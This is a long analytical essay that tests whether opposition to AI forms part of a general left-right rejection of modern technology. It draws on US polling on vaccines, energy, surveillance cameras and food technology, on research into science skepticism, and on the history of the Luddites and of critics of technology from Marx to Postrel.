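Republicans used to trust the measles vaccine at least as much as Democrats did. *Republicans slightly more likely than Democrats to say measles vaccine is safe* (2015), a post on the conservative blog Hot Air, describes a Pew poll in which the share of Republicans who thought the vaccine was safe was 84 percentage points higher than the share who didn't. Of the 20 groups Pew compared, only college graduates were more favorable.

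The American right is now more skeptical of vaccines than the left. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 92 percent of Democrats thought the benefits of the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine outweigh its risks, while the Republican share had fallen from 91 percent in 2016 to 78 percent. Republican support for requiring the vaccine in schools fell about twice as far, from 79 percent in 2019 to 52 percent, which suggests that many Republicans object to the requirement more than to the vaccine. But confidence in the science has fallen too. The 19th (2025) reports that in the same survey, 80 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans were extremely or very confident that childhood vaccines work, and only 35 percent of Republicans had high confidence in the safety testing.

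Republicans and Democrats are even further apart on vaccine policy. In an April survey by Harvard's school of public health, 65 percent of Republicans and 18 percent of Democrats supported cutting the number of vaccines on the childhood schedule, according to EMARKETER's *Childhood vaccine doubts increase among US consumers*. But independents were less confident than either party in the safety of vaccines in general when Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, surveyed Americans in 2026. Sixty-five percent of independents were at least somewhat confident, compared with 75 percent of Republicans and 91 percent of Democrats.

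Opinion on wind and solar power has followed a similar course, but more steeply. In 2020, 65 percent of Republicans told Pew that the country should give renewable energy priority over fossil fuels. By March 2026 only 28 percent said so, compared with 83 percent of Democrats, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Shifting Views on Energy Issues* (2026). In a Gallup poll from the same month, 81 percent of Democrats and 22 percent of Republicans wanted more emphasis on wind, and 87 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans wanted more on solar (*Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear*, 2026).

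Most of these Republicans want oil, coal and natural gas instead, the fuels that powered the industrial age, so the backlash is hard to read as a retreat from industrial society.

Democrats support nuclear power less than Republicans do, but support is growing in both parties. Gallup found that 52 percent of Republicans and 42 percent of Democrats wanted more emphasis on it, with the Democratic figure up 10 points since 2021. The national figure, 46 percent, was the highest Gallup had recorded. But 53 percent of Americans, including 59 percent of Democrats, would oppose a nuclear plant in their area, while 59 percent of Republicans would favor one. Local opposition has weakened, exceeding support by 13 to 29 points in Gallup's polls from 2001 to 2007 and by 8 points in 2026. Gallup found much more opposition to a local AI data center, at 71 percent.

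Smith doesn't list nuclear power, but public attitudes toward it count against the idea of a general retreat. People have recently become more accepting of nuclear power, which would be unlikely if they had lost faith in science and industry.

### Food and driverless cars

In a US survey published in 2016 by the psychologists Sydney Scott, Yoel Inbar and Paul Rozin, 64 percent of respondents opposed genetic modification of plants and animals. Of those opponents, 71 percent agreed that it should be prohibited no matter what the risks and benefits were. These absolute opponents were also more easily disgusted than other respondents, both in general and by the thought of eating genetically modified food.

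No payment or safety rule would satisfy them, so in that respect they are closer to the homesteader than to the farmer. But they don't seem to belong to either political side. The psychologist Bastiaan Rutjens notes in *What makes people distrust science* that Scott's team and another led by the cognitive scientist Stephan Lewandowsky both found no relation between political ideology and attitudes to genetic modification.

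Legislation against lab-grown meat has come from the right, although meat grown from animal cells without slaughtering an animal might be expected to provoke the same disgust. Florida and Alabama banned its sale in 2024. Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska, Indiana and Texas followed in 2025, the last two with bans that expire after two years. All seven states had Republican governors. Hardly any Americans had had the chance to buy the product by then, so the bans can't be a response to harm.

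Disgust at an unnatural food may partly explain the bans on cultivated meat, but so may the interests of cattle ranchers, whose products it would compete with. Governor DeSantis presented Florida's ban as resistance to a "global elite". The bans are also weaker evidence of public opinion than polls would be, because they show how legislators voted but not how many voters cared.

Driverless cars are the least settled case. Few figures break down opinion on them by party. The Teamsters union wants laws that keep a human driver in commercial vehicles, while San Franciscans have grown fonder of robotaxis as they ride in them. Driverless cars are also AI products, so a person who opposes both AI and driverless cars may be objecting only to AI.

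### The revolt against Flock cameras

The same caution applies to Flock Safety's roadside cameras, which drew the most sudden bipartisan opposition of any technology in 2026. The cameras use AI to record the license plate, make and other features of every passing car, and police can search the records and share them with other forces. By the company's count, they are in 6,000 communities, in every state but Alaska (Rankin, *Flock cameras become midterm campaign target*, 2026). There are more than 120,000 cameras, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026).

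The backlash grew as journalists documented misuse. An officer in Reynoldsburg, Ohio, used the system more than 40 times to track a former partner. TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026) reports that by the end of August, Secure Justice had counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them that month. Jalopnik's *Conservative And Liberal States Seem United In Their Dislike Of Flock Cameras* reports a lower count from DeFlock, just over 90 from January 2025 to August 2026. Both groups campaign against the cameras, and even the higher count is less than 4 percent of the communities Flock claims to serve.

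The places that dropped Flock's cameras were politically mixed. Tempe, a left-leaning city in Arizona, switched off its cameras one Wednesday in August, and Cave Creek, a right-leaning town nearby, did the same three hours later (Fortune, 2026). Lago Vista in Texas, which Donald Trump carried by 20 points, ended its contract by a unanimous council vote. Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, and his Republican opponent both said they would welcome a statewide ban. In November, voters rejected the cameras in numerous local referendums (Wilkins, 2026, *Flock Safety Hits Staff With Massive Layoffs*). The company cut 28 percent of its staff on December 2 and blamed slower growth (DiRienzo, 2026, *Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech*).

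The polls are less tidy than the politicians:

- In July 2026 the Republican polling firm Cygnal (2026) found that 61 percent of Republican voters and 56 percent of Democrats supported automatic license plate readers.
- CivicScience, which named Flock as an example, found support from 59 percent of Republicans and 45 percent of Democrats.
- A YouGov survey of 20,000 people found 46 percent against the company's cameras in their communities and 38 percent in favor, a reversal from the year before, according to Slashdot's *As Backlash Grows, More Americans Now Oppose Automated Police License Plate Readers*.
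- In mid-September 66 percent of Democrats, 70 percent of independents and 55 percent of Republicans were concerned about the use of Flock cameras, according to Navigator Research's *What the Flock?* (2026), a poll of registered voters.

News about officers stalking people probably explains some of the souring between July and September, and some may come from asking about a notorious company instead of a type of device. The party difference is more consistent, with Republicans friendlier to the cameras in all three polls that report results by party. Navigator Research found that "MAGA" Republicans, Trump's most committed supporters, were the only partisan group more in favor than against, by 46 to 40 percent. Some right-wing writers have defended Flock as a crime-fighting tool, which Tech Policy Press complained about.

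Left and right give different reasons for wanting Flock cameras removed. NHPR's *Flock cameras draw opposition from across the political spectrum* (2026) reports that progressives cite the tracking of immigrants and people seeking abortions, while conservatives cite the danger of a national gun registry. Both fear the power that the records could give a government. Their objection draws on the right to be left alone by the state, which is itself a modern idea. DeFlock, which rejects any compromise over the cameras, bases its case on the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution.

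Most opponents seem more flexible than DeFlock. The National Policing Institute's *What the Public Thinks About License Plate Readers* surveyed 1,435 US adults and found that 54.4 percent opposed police use of the readers in their community. But 88.3 percent accepted them for finding missing or abducted children, compared with 17.7 percent for monitoring protests. And 57.5 percent said their support would rise if the local police adopted the safeguards they had picked. Denver was not rejecting the technology itself when it dropped Flock in February, since it then hired another company, Axon, to run its license plate readers under stricter rules on keeping and sharing data.

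Some commentators treat opposition to the cameras and to AI as one fight. *Fighting AI and Flock, today's Luddites are the revolutionaries we need*, a column in the Philadelphia Inquirer, describes resistance to the cameras, AI and data centers as a single uprising. It celebrates an Ohio man whom a grand jury refused to indict for allegedly destroying a camera. Some people do oppose both technologies. Rankin interviewed one of them, Josh Chavez of West Texas, who installs heating and air conditioning, the latter of which is also on Smith's list. Chavez speaks out against data centers and sees the cameras as a way for the government to seek power and technology companies to seek money.

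DeSantis may be the best example of opposition to many technologies at once. His administration ordered license plate readers off state highway land, and he has also acted against data centers, lab-grown meat and school vaccine mandates. He presents most of these actions as protecting people from the state or from elites, although the meat ban takes a choice away from shoppers. It is unclear whether many Floridians share all of these positions.

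### What party loyalty would predict

The party splits on these technologies don't line up. Democrats are the more skeptical side on some and Republicans on others.

| Question put to Americans | Poll | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | More skeptical side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University, March 2026 | 49 | 28 | Democrats |
| Concerned about Flock cameras | Navigator Research, September 2026 | 66 | 55 | Democrats |
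| More emphasis on nuclear power | Gallup, March 2026 | 42 | 52 | Democrats |
| Extremely or very confident that childhood vaccines work | Pew, in The 19th, 2025 | 80 | 48 | Republicans |
| More emphasis on solar power | Gallup, March 2026 | 87 | 38 | Republicans |
| More emphasis on wind power | Gallup, March 2026 | 81 | 22 | Republicans |

These splits can be used to roughly predict how the attitudes correlate. If the public were half Democrats and half Republicans, and strong worry about AI were unrelated to doubts about vaccines within each party, the shares in the table imply that 12.2 percent of people would have both attitudes. If the two were unrelated across the whole public, 13.9 percent would. The difference corresponds to a correlation of about −0.07. The same calculation gives −0.13 for worry about AI and not wanting more wind power, and +0.02 for worry about AI and not wanting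 more nuclear power.

These are simplified illustrations, but they show that party loyalty alone would make AI's most worried critics slightly *less* likely than other people to doubt vaccines or wind power. If the same people do oppose everything on the list, something other than party must explain why.

### When researchers ask the same people

Psychologists have looked for a common attitude behind opposition to different technologies, mostly under the name of science skepticism. In *Science skepticism across 24 countries*, Rutjens, Sengupta and colleagues (2021) surveyed 5,973 people about whether human emissions cause climate change, whether vaccinations cause autism, whether GM food is safe and reliable, and whether humans evolved from earlier animals. Only vaccines and GM food are technologies, but the comparison is still useful because a general hostility to science should show up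 on all four topics.

The table shows how much skepticism, measured on a seven-point scale, changes with a one-step rise in each trait when the other traits stay the same. An asterisk marks results that chance would produce less than 1 percent of the time.

| Trait | Climate change | Vaccines | GM food | Evolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political conservatism | 0.139* | 0.046* | −0.041 | 0.060* |
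| Moral purity concerns | −0.005 | 0.084* | 0.167* | 0.169* |
| Scientific literacy | −0.044 | −0.111* | −0.203* | −0.140* |
| Belief that companies corrupt science | −0.084* | 0.045* | 0.132* | −0.001 |
| General faith in science | −0.139* | −0.095* | −0.226* | −0.259* |

Low general faith in science comes closest to a common cause of skepticism. People who scored one point higher on a seven-point scale of faith in science were less skeptical on all four subjects, but only by about a tenth to a quarter of a point. The effects of the other traits varied by subject. Conservatism mattered most for climate change and had no significant effect on skepticism of GM food. People who thought companies corrupt science were more skeptical of GM food but less skeptical of climate change, which makes sense if they distrust both seed companies and oil companies.

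A country's average skepticism also varied by topic. French respondents were the most skeptical of GM food but less skeptical than average about climate change. Egyptians were the most skeptical of vaccines and evolution but also less skeptical than average about climate change.

The participants were volunteers, about two-thirds of them men, and only 254 were in the United States, so the national averages deserve less weight than the comparison between topics. Rutjens and colleagues analyzed what predicts each kind of skepticism, but they did not analyze how often vaccine skeptics are also GM skeptics.

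Moral purity is the other trait linked to attitudes on several subjects. It was measured partly by agreement that some acts are wrong because they are unnatural. In 2020, Kaitlin Raimi and colleagues built a questionnaire to measure a similar trait, aversion to tampering with nature. They found that people who scored high on it tended to oppose geoengineering (large-scale intervention in the climate), GM organisms, pesticides, cloning, gene therapy and nanoparticles.

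The technologies that people oppose as unnatural seem to be mostly biological and chemical. According to the review *Bioengineering microbial communities*, people define "natural" chiefly by the absence of additives, pollution and human interference, so lab-grown meat easily strikes them as unnatural. A chatbot doesn't obviously tamper with nature, and wind power has at least as good a claim to be natural as coal. The aversion isn't simply religious, either. *Public attitudes to potential synthetic cells applications* notes that theologians don't accuse synthetic biology of "playing God" and that secular critics are more likely to do so.

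Few studies cover AI and other technologies in the same questionnaire, and fewer still include the technologies on Smith's list. The largest recent study that helps is *Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026). It uses World Values Survey interviews from 2024 and 2025 with 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories, including the United States. Of the 33,803 who gave a view on whether AI is good or bad for humanity, 57.4 percent thought it was good.

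Flanders and Nungsari trained a model to predict people's answer about AI from 287 other items in the survey. The best predictor was whether people thought science and technology make the world better or worse. It was among the ten strongest predictors at least some of the time in every country. In a group of ten mostly rich and secular societies that includes the United States, people one standard deviation more optimistic about science and technology were 14.3 percentage points more likely to think AI is good, with other values held constant. That converts roughly to a correlation of 0.3.

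This is the best evidence for the third premise. Opinions of AI are related to opinions of technology as a whole, and people who think science has made the world worse are more likely to oppose AI. Flanders and Nungsari also cite earlier support from a 2023 study by Veckalov and colleagues, in which broad worldviews shaped attitudes to AI, nanotechnology and human gene editing.

Even with a correlation of 0.3, 35 percent of AI's opponents in the half-and-half example would be optimists about technology in general. Views of AI could also influence views of technology, since a person angry about AI in 2025 may well have had AI in mind when asked about "technology". In Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco, optimism about science had no clear relation to views of AI. AI was also more popular there than in the richer group, at 65.7 percent of those with an opinion compared with 61.0 percent.

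Flanders and Nungsari also tested something close to Smith's picture of a civilization dividing over modernity. They sorted everyone into eleven groups by values and social position, without using their views of AI, and then compared how the groups rated it. Religious social traditionalists were the least favorable, at 49.1 percent, and a secular, individualist group was the most favorable, at 62.2 percent. Those two results fit Smith's picture, but three other religious or traditional groups were at about 60 percent, ahead of the most secular and cosmopolitan group at 54.1 percent. Group membership accounted for 0.7 percent of the variation in opinion. This method should have had a good chance of detecting an anti-modern camp that opposed AI, if one existed.

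A general attitude to technology therefore probably exists, but it is too weak to make most opponents of AI also oppose vaccines, nuclear reactors or wind farms. The Americans who have it don't seem to be concentrated in one party. In a survey of nearly 5,000 US adults by DuBois and colleagues, described in the editorial *Insights in ELSI in science and genetics 2024–2025*, acceptance of evolution and moral beliefs about promoting health predicted support for genomic medicine, including mRNA vaccines, more strongly than party did. Republicans tend to be more skeptical of vaccines and wind power, and Democrats of nuclear power and AI, so an American who opposed all four would be siding with skeptics in both parties.

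## Critics of technology on the left and right before AI

People on the left and right attacked the same machines, and later the same companies, long before AI. Those episodes show what such alliances were based on, and whether any was based on a shared rejection of modernity, but they can't prove anything about the motives of AI's opponents today.

The Luddites' name is back in use. Stening reports that The Wall Street Journal declared 2026 "Hot Luddite Summer".

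### What the Luddites wanted

The Luddites took their name from Ned Ludd, supposedly an apprentice who was told to adjust the needles of his knitting frame and flattened them with a hammer. They made most of their attacks in 1811 and 1812, during a trade depression and after two bad harvests. Randall (2006), in *'Engines of Mischief'*, describes three regional Luddite movements with different grievances.

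| Region | Trade | Main targets | Main demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Midlands, around Nottingham | Framework knitters, who made stockings and lace | Wide frames, and frames worked at reduced rates | The old piece rates, properly made goods, limits on untrained labor |
| Yorkshire | Croppers, who finished woolen cloth by hand | Shearing frames | Removal of the machines |
| Lancashire and Cheshire | Cotton weavers | Steam-powered looms | Removal of the looms, alongside protests over food prices and politics |

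In Nottinghamshire, where the attacks began, knitters had worked on stocking frames for about two centuries and had long accepted wide frames for making pantaloons. They objected when hosiers, the merchants who controlled the trade, began using wide frames for "cut-ups", cheap stockings cut from flat cloth and sewn up the back. Making cut-ups took little training, so it undercut skilled knitters' pay.

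According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, the first protesters, knitters in the village of Arnold, disabled knitting frames without breaking them. They removed the wires that made the frames work and left the wires in churches as "hostages" until employers behaved. When that failed, a crowd smashed 50 or 60 frames in one night. That November, Luddites broke into a hosier's house and destroyed his wide frames but spared the standard ones.

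In a letter of February 1812, reproduced in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, a magistrate identified resentment of hosiers who underpaid as the main motive throughout the Luddite attacks, but admitted that he could trace no motive for some of them. A reward poster from the same winter describes the destruction of five frames whose workers were all paid the full rate, so the Luddites' aim was less consistent than their admirers sometimes suggest.

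The Yorkshire croppers had better reason to hate the machine itself, because the shearing frame would abolish their trade. One master, James Brook, dismantled his new frame for fear of them, but they smashed it and left all his other shears undamaged. In April 1812 they attacked a fortified mill at Rawfolds, where two of them were fatally wounded. Later that month Luddites shot dead a mill owner, William Horsfall.

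The government treated frame-breaking as close to insurrection. It was already punishable by up to 14 years' transportation to a penal colony, and in early 1812 Parliament made it a capital crime over Lord Byron's objections. Randall cites an estimate of 35,000 soldiers and militiamen available against the Luddites. Mass hangings in January 1813 ended the main threat. The knitters had also tried lawful means, gathering over 10,000 signatures in days for a bill to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected it.

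### Were they against machines?

Historians have mostly abandoned the idea that the original Luddites blindly opposed technology. Hobsbawm (1952), in *The machine breakers*, called much machine-breaking "collective bargaining by riot". Knitters worked in scattered villages and had no strike funds, so employers could easily defeat a walkout, but breaking an employer's knitting frames guaranteed that nobody else would do the work.

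Hobsbawm recognized a separate kind of machine-breaking that was aimed at new labor-saving devices, but thought it was selective too. Lancashire rioters of 1778–80 spared spinning jennies with 24 spindles or fewer, which were suitable for cottages, and destroyed larger ones that were suitable only for factories. Printers put up little resistance to power presses after 1815 because the presses didn't worsen their position. Griffin reaches a similar view of farm laborers, who in many places had tolerated threshing machines for decades before smashing them in 1830.

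Randall also rejects the picture of blind hostility to machines, but he finds that resistance to labor-saving technology was the one thing the three regions had in common. The claim that the Luddites objected only to how employers used machines is hard to defend in the case of the croppers. They would hardly have welcomed a shearing frame under kinder management, unless it came with some other way to earn a living. Even so, they were defending a trade within an industrial economy and did not oppose industry as a whole.

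The Luddites objected to one part of modernity, the free market in labor. The knitters appealed to a royal charter that they believed outlawed shoddy goods, and their leader Gravener Henson complained of "Dr Smith's Disciples", followers of the economist Adam Smith. This appeal to custom won them allies with very different politics. In the north, radicals who wanted to overthrow the government took up their cause. Some paternalists, who believed that the upper ranks owed protection to the poor, also supported them. One paternalist, Thomas Becher, wanted Parliament to fix the rent that knitters paid for their frames.

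Ordinary people's sympathy is harder to measure. Hobsbawm inferred overwhelming support from the fact that nobody in Nottinghamshire denounced a Luddite. But a December 1811 notice, transcribed in The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, threatened informers with death, which would have kept many people quiet whatever they thought.

### Marx, Marcuse and the question of neutral machines

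Marx wrote in *Capital Volume One* (1867) that the Luddites had attacked the wrong thing. Workers needed "time and experience" to distinguish machinery from "its employment by capital". In his view, a machine in itself shortens working hours and makes society richer, but its owner uses it to lengthen the working day and drive down wages.

Marx used the example of a carpet factory to dispute the claim, held by economists of his time, that machinery frees enough money to rehire the workers it displaces. A manufacturer employs 100 workers at £30 a year each, then replaces 50 of them with machinery costing £1,500. The £1,500 that paid their wages has gone into the machinery, so none is left to rehire them. If the machinery cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would pay about 16 of the 50, and fewer once some of it was spent on materials for them to work with. Marx accepted that other industries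 might grow and hire people, but thought this was little comfort to a carpet maker whose skill was now worthless.

Marx also complained that defenders of the factory system treated any attack on the capitalist use of machines as an attack on machines. He compared them to Bill Sikes, the murderer in *Oliver Twist*, and imagined him in court blaming the knife for a cut throat and asking whether knives should be abolished. Opponents of data centers who object to being called "anti-tech" make a similar complaint.

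Marx's distinction between machines and their use has two weaknesses. Some machine-breakers had already grasped it, as the spinning jennies they spared show. And Marx himself described inventions whose sole purpose was to defeat strikes. It is difficult to separate a machine from its use when an employer has it designed to make skilled workers dispensable.

Herbert Marcuse, a German-born philosopher who taught in the United States, took that point much further. In *One-Dimensional Man* (Marcuse, 1964), he argued that domination is already present in the "concept and construction of techniques". Every society chooses which technologies to develop, he reasoned, but powerful interests dominate the choice, and the results limit what people can do and even what they want. He thought that rich societies hold together because the system delivers a comfortable life, so most people see no reason to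 oppose it, and that a change of owner would leave much of this in place.

The student movements of the 1960s, known as the New Left, took up this suspicion. Protesters at Berkeley in 1964 wore computer punch cards to protest that the university was processing them like data. According to *The Politics of Meaning* (Feenberg, 2016), the tradition that Marcuse completed was the ideological basis of the New Left and its successors, including environmentalism.

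Marcuse hoped for too much from machines to fit Smith's idea of a rejection of modernity, even though his criticism sounds like one. He thought that automation could free people from toil and that central control of production might make individuals more independent. Feenberg, in *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, finds it contradictory that Marcuse says technology can't be separated from its use and then wants socialists to use it. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas moved back toward the view that technology is neutral. *Philosophies of Technologies*, in its conclusion *Marcuse’s Critique of Technology Today*, reports that Habermas saw no capitalist bias in technology and worried only when it intruded on the part of life that depends on people talking to each other.

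Conservatives of the time didn't see Marcuse as an ally. Ronald Reagan, then governor of California, and Pope Paul VI both condemned him (Cressman, 2014, *On Fifty Years of One-Dimensional Man and a Critical Philosophy of Technology*).

### The Southern Agrarians

The American right had its own critics of industry. In 1930 twelve Southern writers, most of them connected with Vanderbilt University, published *I'll Take My Stand*. Campbell, in *The Agrarians*, describes it as a defense of what they saw as Southern virtue against Northern industrialization. Castilho (2012), in *The Southern Agrarians and Utopia*, writes that they also opposed modernity, cities and the money economy.

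The book opens with a statement of principles, written mainly by the poet John Crowe Ransom. It argues that industry turns work into something to get through, and that people who no longer enjoy their work can't enjoy their leisure either. It also argues that religion "can hardly expect to flourish" in an industrial society, a claim The American Conservative has quoted with approval. Ransom reasoned that religion depends on submitting to a nature that people did not make and can't fully understand, whereas industry encourages them to believe they have mastered it.

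Andrew Lytle's essay makes the economic case. A farmer who switches from mules to a tractor needs cash to buy, fuel and eventually replace it. To earn it, he must grow crops for sale instead of food for his family, and he can then lose the farm if prices fall. Lytle advised farmers to "throw out the radio and take down the fiddle from the wall".

Marx would have recognized the farmer's loss of independence but rejected the Agrarians' remedy. He wanted workers to take over the factories, whereas the Agrarians wanted far fewer factories and many more small farms. They suspected that socialism was the logical end of industrialism. Several of them later contributed to *Who Owns America?* (1936), which attacked big business and called for widespread ownership of property, a demand that many left-wing populists shared.

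Of these critics, the Agrarians come closest to anti-modernity from the right, because no wage or safety rule would have satisfied them. But their statement of principles allowed for some industry and for city life, and Murphy, in *The Rebuke of History*, calls their position "radical conservatism". They also wanted to conserve something narrower than "land and custom" suggests. One contributor to the Agrarians' book, Robert Penn Warren, defended racial segregation in it, a position he later repudiated. Even if the left agreed with the Agrarians about tractors and banks, it was fighting for racial equality and could not join a defense of Southern tradition.

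### Two writers whom both sides cite

Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist and Protestant theologian, is probably the critic of technology with the widest following across the political spectrum. His main book, published in French in 1954 and in English as *The Technological Society* in 1964, is about "technique", by which he meant all methods chosen for their efficiency, in offices and schools as well as factories. Ellul argued that technique is beyond anyone's control. Once a more efficient method exists, a firm or country that declines it loses to one that adopts it. The new method then causes problems, which people try to solve with another technique.

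Ellul saw capitalist and communist countries as being in the same position, so although he had learned much from Marx, he couldn't accept Marx's solution. Left-wing readers, especially in the green movement, take from Ellul the idea that efficiency is a form of power and that economic growth is not neutral. Religious conservatives take the argument that technique strips the world of the sacred and then becomes sacred itself. Ted Kaczynski also read Ellul and used his ideas to make a case for violent revolution that Ellul never made.

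Christopher Lasch, an American historian, began on the socialist left and kept much of its economics while becoming more conservative about family and culture. In *The True and Only Heaven* (1991), he asked why serious people still believed in progress. He thought both parties were committed to endless growth in consumption. In his view, liberals expected this growth to bring equality, while conservatives praised the family but backed the markets that were undermining it. He contrasted both with the small farmers and artisans of the nineteenth century, who valued independence and accepted that life has limits.

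Socialists can use Lasch's account of how big companies took skill and control away from workers. Conservatives prefer his defense of family, religion and neighborhood, and his attack on mobile, educated elites in *The Revolt of the Elites* (1995). Each side tends to ignore what the other likes. A conservative who quotes Lasch on elites may not want to break up corporations, and a socialist who quotes him on work may reject his writing on feminism. Citations of Lasch in both left-wing and right-wing essays about AI are therefore weak evidence that the writers share a worldview.

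### Loving machines and hating modernity

The third premise of the strong claim is that hostility to technology is a sign of a wider hostility to modern life. In *Reactionary Modernism* (1984), the historian Jeffrey Herf examined German writers and engineers between the First World War and the fall of the Nazis who were hostile to modern life but loved machines. They despised parliaments, liberal individualism and the Enlightenment's faith in reason.

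German nationalists had usually contrasted *Kultur*, the deep spiritual life of a nation, with *Zivilisation*, the shallow commercial life they associated with Britain, France and America. They counted technology as part of *Zivilisation*. Herf showed how writers such as Ernst Jünger and Oswald Spengler made it part of *Kultur* instead. Jünger, a veteran, wrote about the machinery of the trenches as an expression of will and beauty, and engineers described their work as a creative act that commerce had corrupted. A nationalist could then want the most advanced industry in Europe without wanting a liberal society. Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, praised a "steely romanticism" suited to the age.

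Some historians doubt that this was reactionary. Thomas Rohkrämer has argued that many of these Germans wanted a different modernity, not a return to the past. Eisenstadt's account of fundamentalists raised the same difficulty. Either way, Herf's nationalists celebrated machines while rejecting liberal society, and the Nottingham knitters accepted industry even though they broke machines. A person's opinion of AI is therefore a poor guide to whether they accept the modern world.

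### Postrel's version of the convergence claim

Before Smith, Virginia Postrel also saw left and right uniting against the future. In *The Future and Its Enemies* (1998), Postrel, then the editor of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that the division between left and right was giving way to one between "dynamists" and "stasists". Dynamists accept open-ended change, in which many people try things and nobody knows the result in advance. Stasists want to prevent or control change. Postrel divided stasists into reactionaries, who want to return to a stable past, and technocrats, who accept progress as long as experts plan it. Her reactionaries included Patrick Buchanan, a conservative who opposed free trade and immigration, and Jeremy Rifkin, a left-wing campaigner against biotechnology.

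Postrel was right that Buchanan and Rifkin used similar language about communities under threat from global markets, and neither man fitted comfortably in his own party. Her scheme also avoids a weakness in Smith's, because it doesn't require every opponent of change to dislike science.

The category of stasists is too broad, though. Technocrats built the interstate highways and put people on the moon, and an official who wants new drugs tested usually supports developing them. Grouping that official with someone who longs for village life makes the anti-progress side look much larger than it is. Postrel also accepted that open-ended change needs stable rules, such as property law and enforceable contracts, so much of the argument between the two camps is about which rules to have.

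Her division also sorts people badly. Attitudes to different technologies are only weakly linked, so many people are probably dynamists about some things and stasists about others.

The 2000 presidential election was an early test of whether stasists could unite. Buchanan ran for the Reform Party and Ralph Nader, a consumer advocate, for the Greens. Both attacked the World Trade Organization and the trade agreement with Mexico and Canada, but they ran against each other because they disagreed on immigration, abortion and almost everything else. Buchanan won 0.4 percent of the vote and Nader won 2.7 percent.

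### The neo-Luddites and the social media backlash

Chellis Glendinning, an American psychologist, came closer than most to Postrel's idea of a reactionary. Her "Notes toward a Neo-Luddite Manifesto" appeared in the Utne Reader, an alternative magazine, in 1990. She wanted to reclaim the word "Luddite" for people who question the modern belief that unrestrained technology means progress. She argued that all technologies are political because their creators build in their own values, such as short-term efficiency and profit. She added that people who judge a device only by its usefulness to themselves overlook its effects on everyone else.

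This goes well beyond Marx and a little beyond Marcuse. Glendinning proposed to dismantle nuclear, chemical and electromagnetic technologies, genetic engineering, television and computers, regardless of who owned them. But Glendinning also wrote in the manifesto that neo-Luddites are not against technology as such, and favored local solar, wind and water power. Two of these three energy sources are on Smith's list of technologies under attack. The movement stayed small. Its best-known gathering, the Second Luddite Congress, met in a Quaker meeting house in Barnesville, Ohio, in April 1996.

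The backlash against social media companies after the 2016 election was far larger and much less philosophical. Democrats blamed Facebook and Twitter for spreading Russian propaganda and false stories that may have helped Donald Trump. In March 2018, newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had worked for Trump's campaign, had obtained the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. Republicans meanwhile accused the same companies of suppressing conservative opinion. Both parties summoned the companies' executives to Congress, and many people came to describe hostility to "Big Tech" as bipartisan.

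Democrats and Republicans wanted opposite things from social media companies. In a June 2020 Pew survey, 73 percent of Democrats approved of the companies labeling inaccurate posts by elected officials, while 71 percent of Republicans disapproved. Ninety percent of Republicans thought it likely that the companies censored political views they disliked, compared with 59 percent of Democrats.

The clearest example is the fight over Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. In 2020 both Joe Biden and Donald Trump called for its repeal. Biden thought it let Facebook spread falsehoods without consequence and wanted companies to remove more posts, while Trump thought it let Twitter censor him and wanted them to remove fewer. Congress didn't repeal the law during Trump's first term or Biden's. Texas passed a law in 2021 to stop large platforms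 from removing posts because of the viewpoint expressed, and California passed one in 2022 that made them report how they dealt with hate speech and disinformation.

An alliance of this kind can also end quickly when one side gets what it wants. In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's owner, dropped its US fact-checking program, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attended Trump's second inauguration. Many Republicans welcomed the change and many Democrats were appalled, although the technology was the same.

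The left and right did agree on protecting children online. In July 2024 the Senate voted 91 to 3 for the Kids Online Safety Act, but the House of Representatives never voted on it. Senators of both parties worried about the same harms, including addiction, bullying and eating disorders. They wanted platforms to have a legal duty to protect young users, similar to the duty manufacturers have to make toys and car seats safe.

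## The left's case against AI

The fourth premise of the strong claim is that left and right share their reasons for opposing AI. Left-wing critics in the United States and Britain argue mostly about jobs, artists' work, electricity and water, surveillance, and who decides how companies use the technology. They disagree with each other about how powerful AI is, and several of their arguments depend on the answer.

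### Jobs and ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders argues that AI will take over much of the work people are now paid to do, and that its owners will keep the proceeds unless workers and the public gain some control. To forecast the job losses, his staff asked ChatGPT to go through the federal government's job descriptions and predict which tasks AI and automation could perform. Based on those predictions, the Senate HELP Committee minority staff's *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025) estimates that nearly 100 million American jobs could be lost within ten years, including 89 percent of fast food and counter jobs and 40 percent of registered nurses' jobs.

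The staff admit that nobody knows what will happen and that the estimate has the limitations of ChatGPT. The estimate also counts tasks that a machine could perform as jobs that would disappear. But a hospital that automated 40 percent of its nurses' tasks might keep all its nurses and treat more patients.

The evidence about what owners want is stronger. The driverless-truck company Kodiak tells investors that rising driver wages are "the problem", and its competitor Aurora advertises "no workers compensation". The staff add that since 1973 American productivity has risen 150 percent while average real weekly pay has fallen by nearly $30. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because it uses the weekly earnings of non-managers, who now work shorter weeks, and leaves out benefits such as health insurance.

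Economists usually reply that displaced workers find new work. Sanders's staff answer that AI might take that work too, since a factory worker can't retrain as a programmer if AI is also doing the programming. If AI becomes that capable, their argument is stronger than Marx's argument about carpet makers, who could at least look for jobs in another industry.

Bernie Sanders's remedies include a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, a tax on robots, and boards on which workers elect 45 percent of the directors. In June 2026 he also introduced a bill to put half the stock of large AI companies into a public fund. A commission would vote the public's shares and could block decisions that hurt people. His Senate office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

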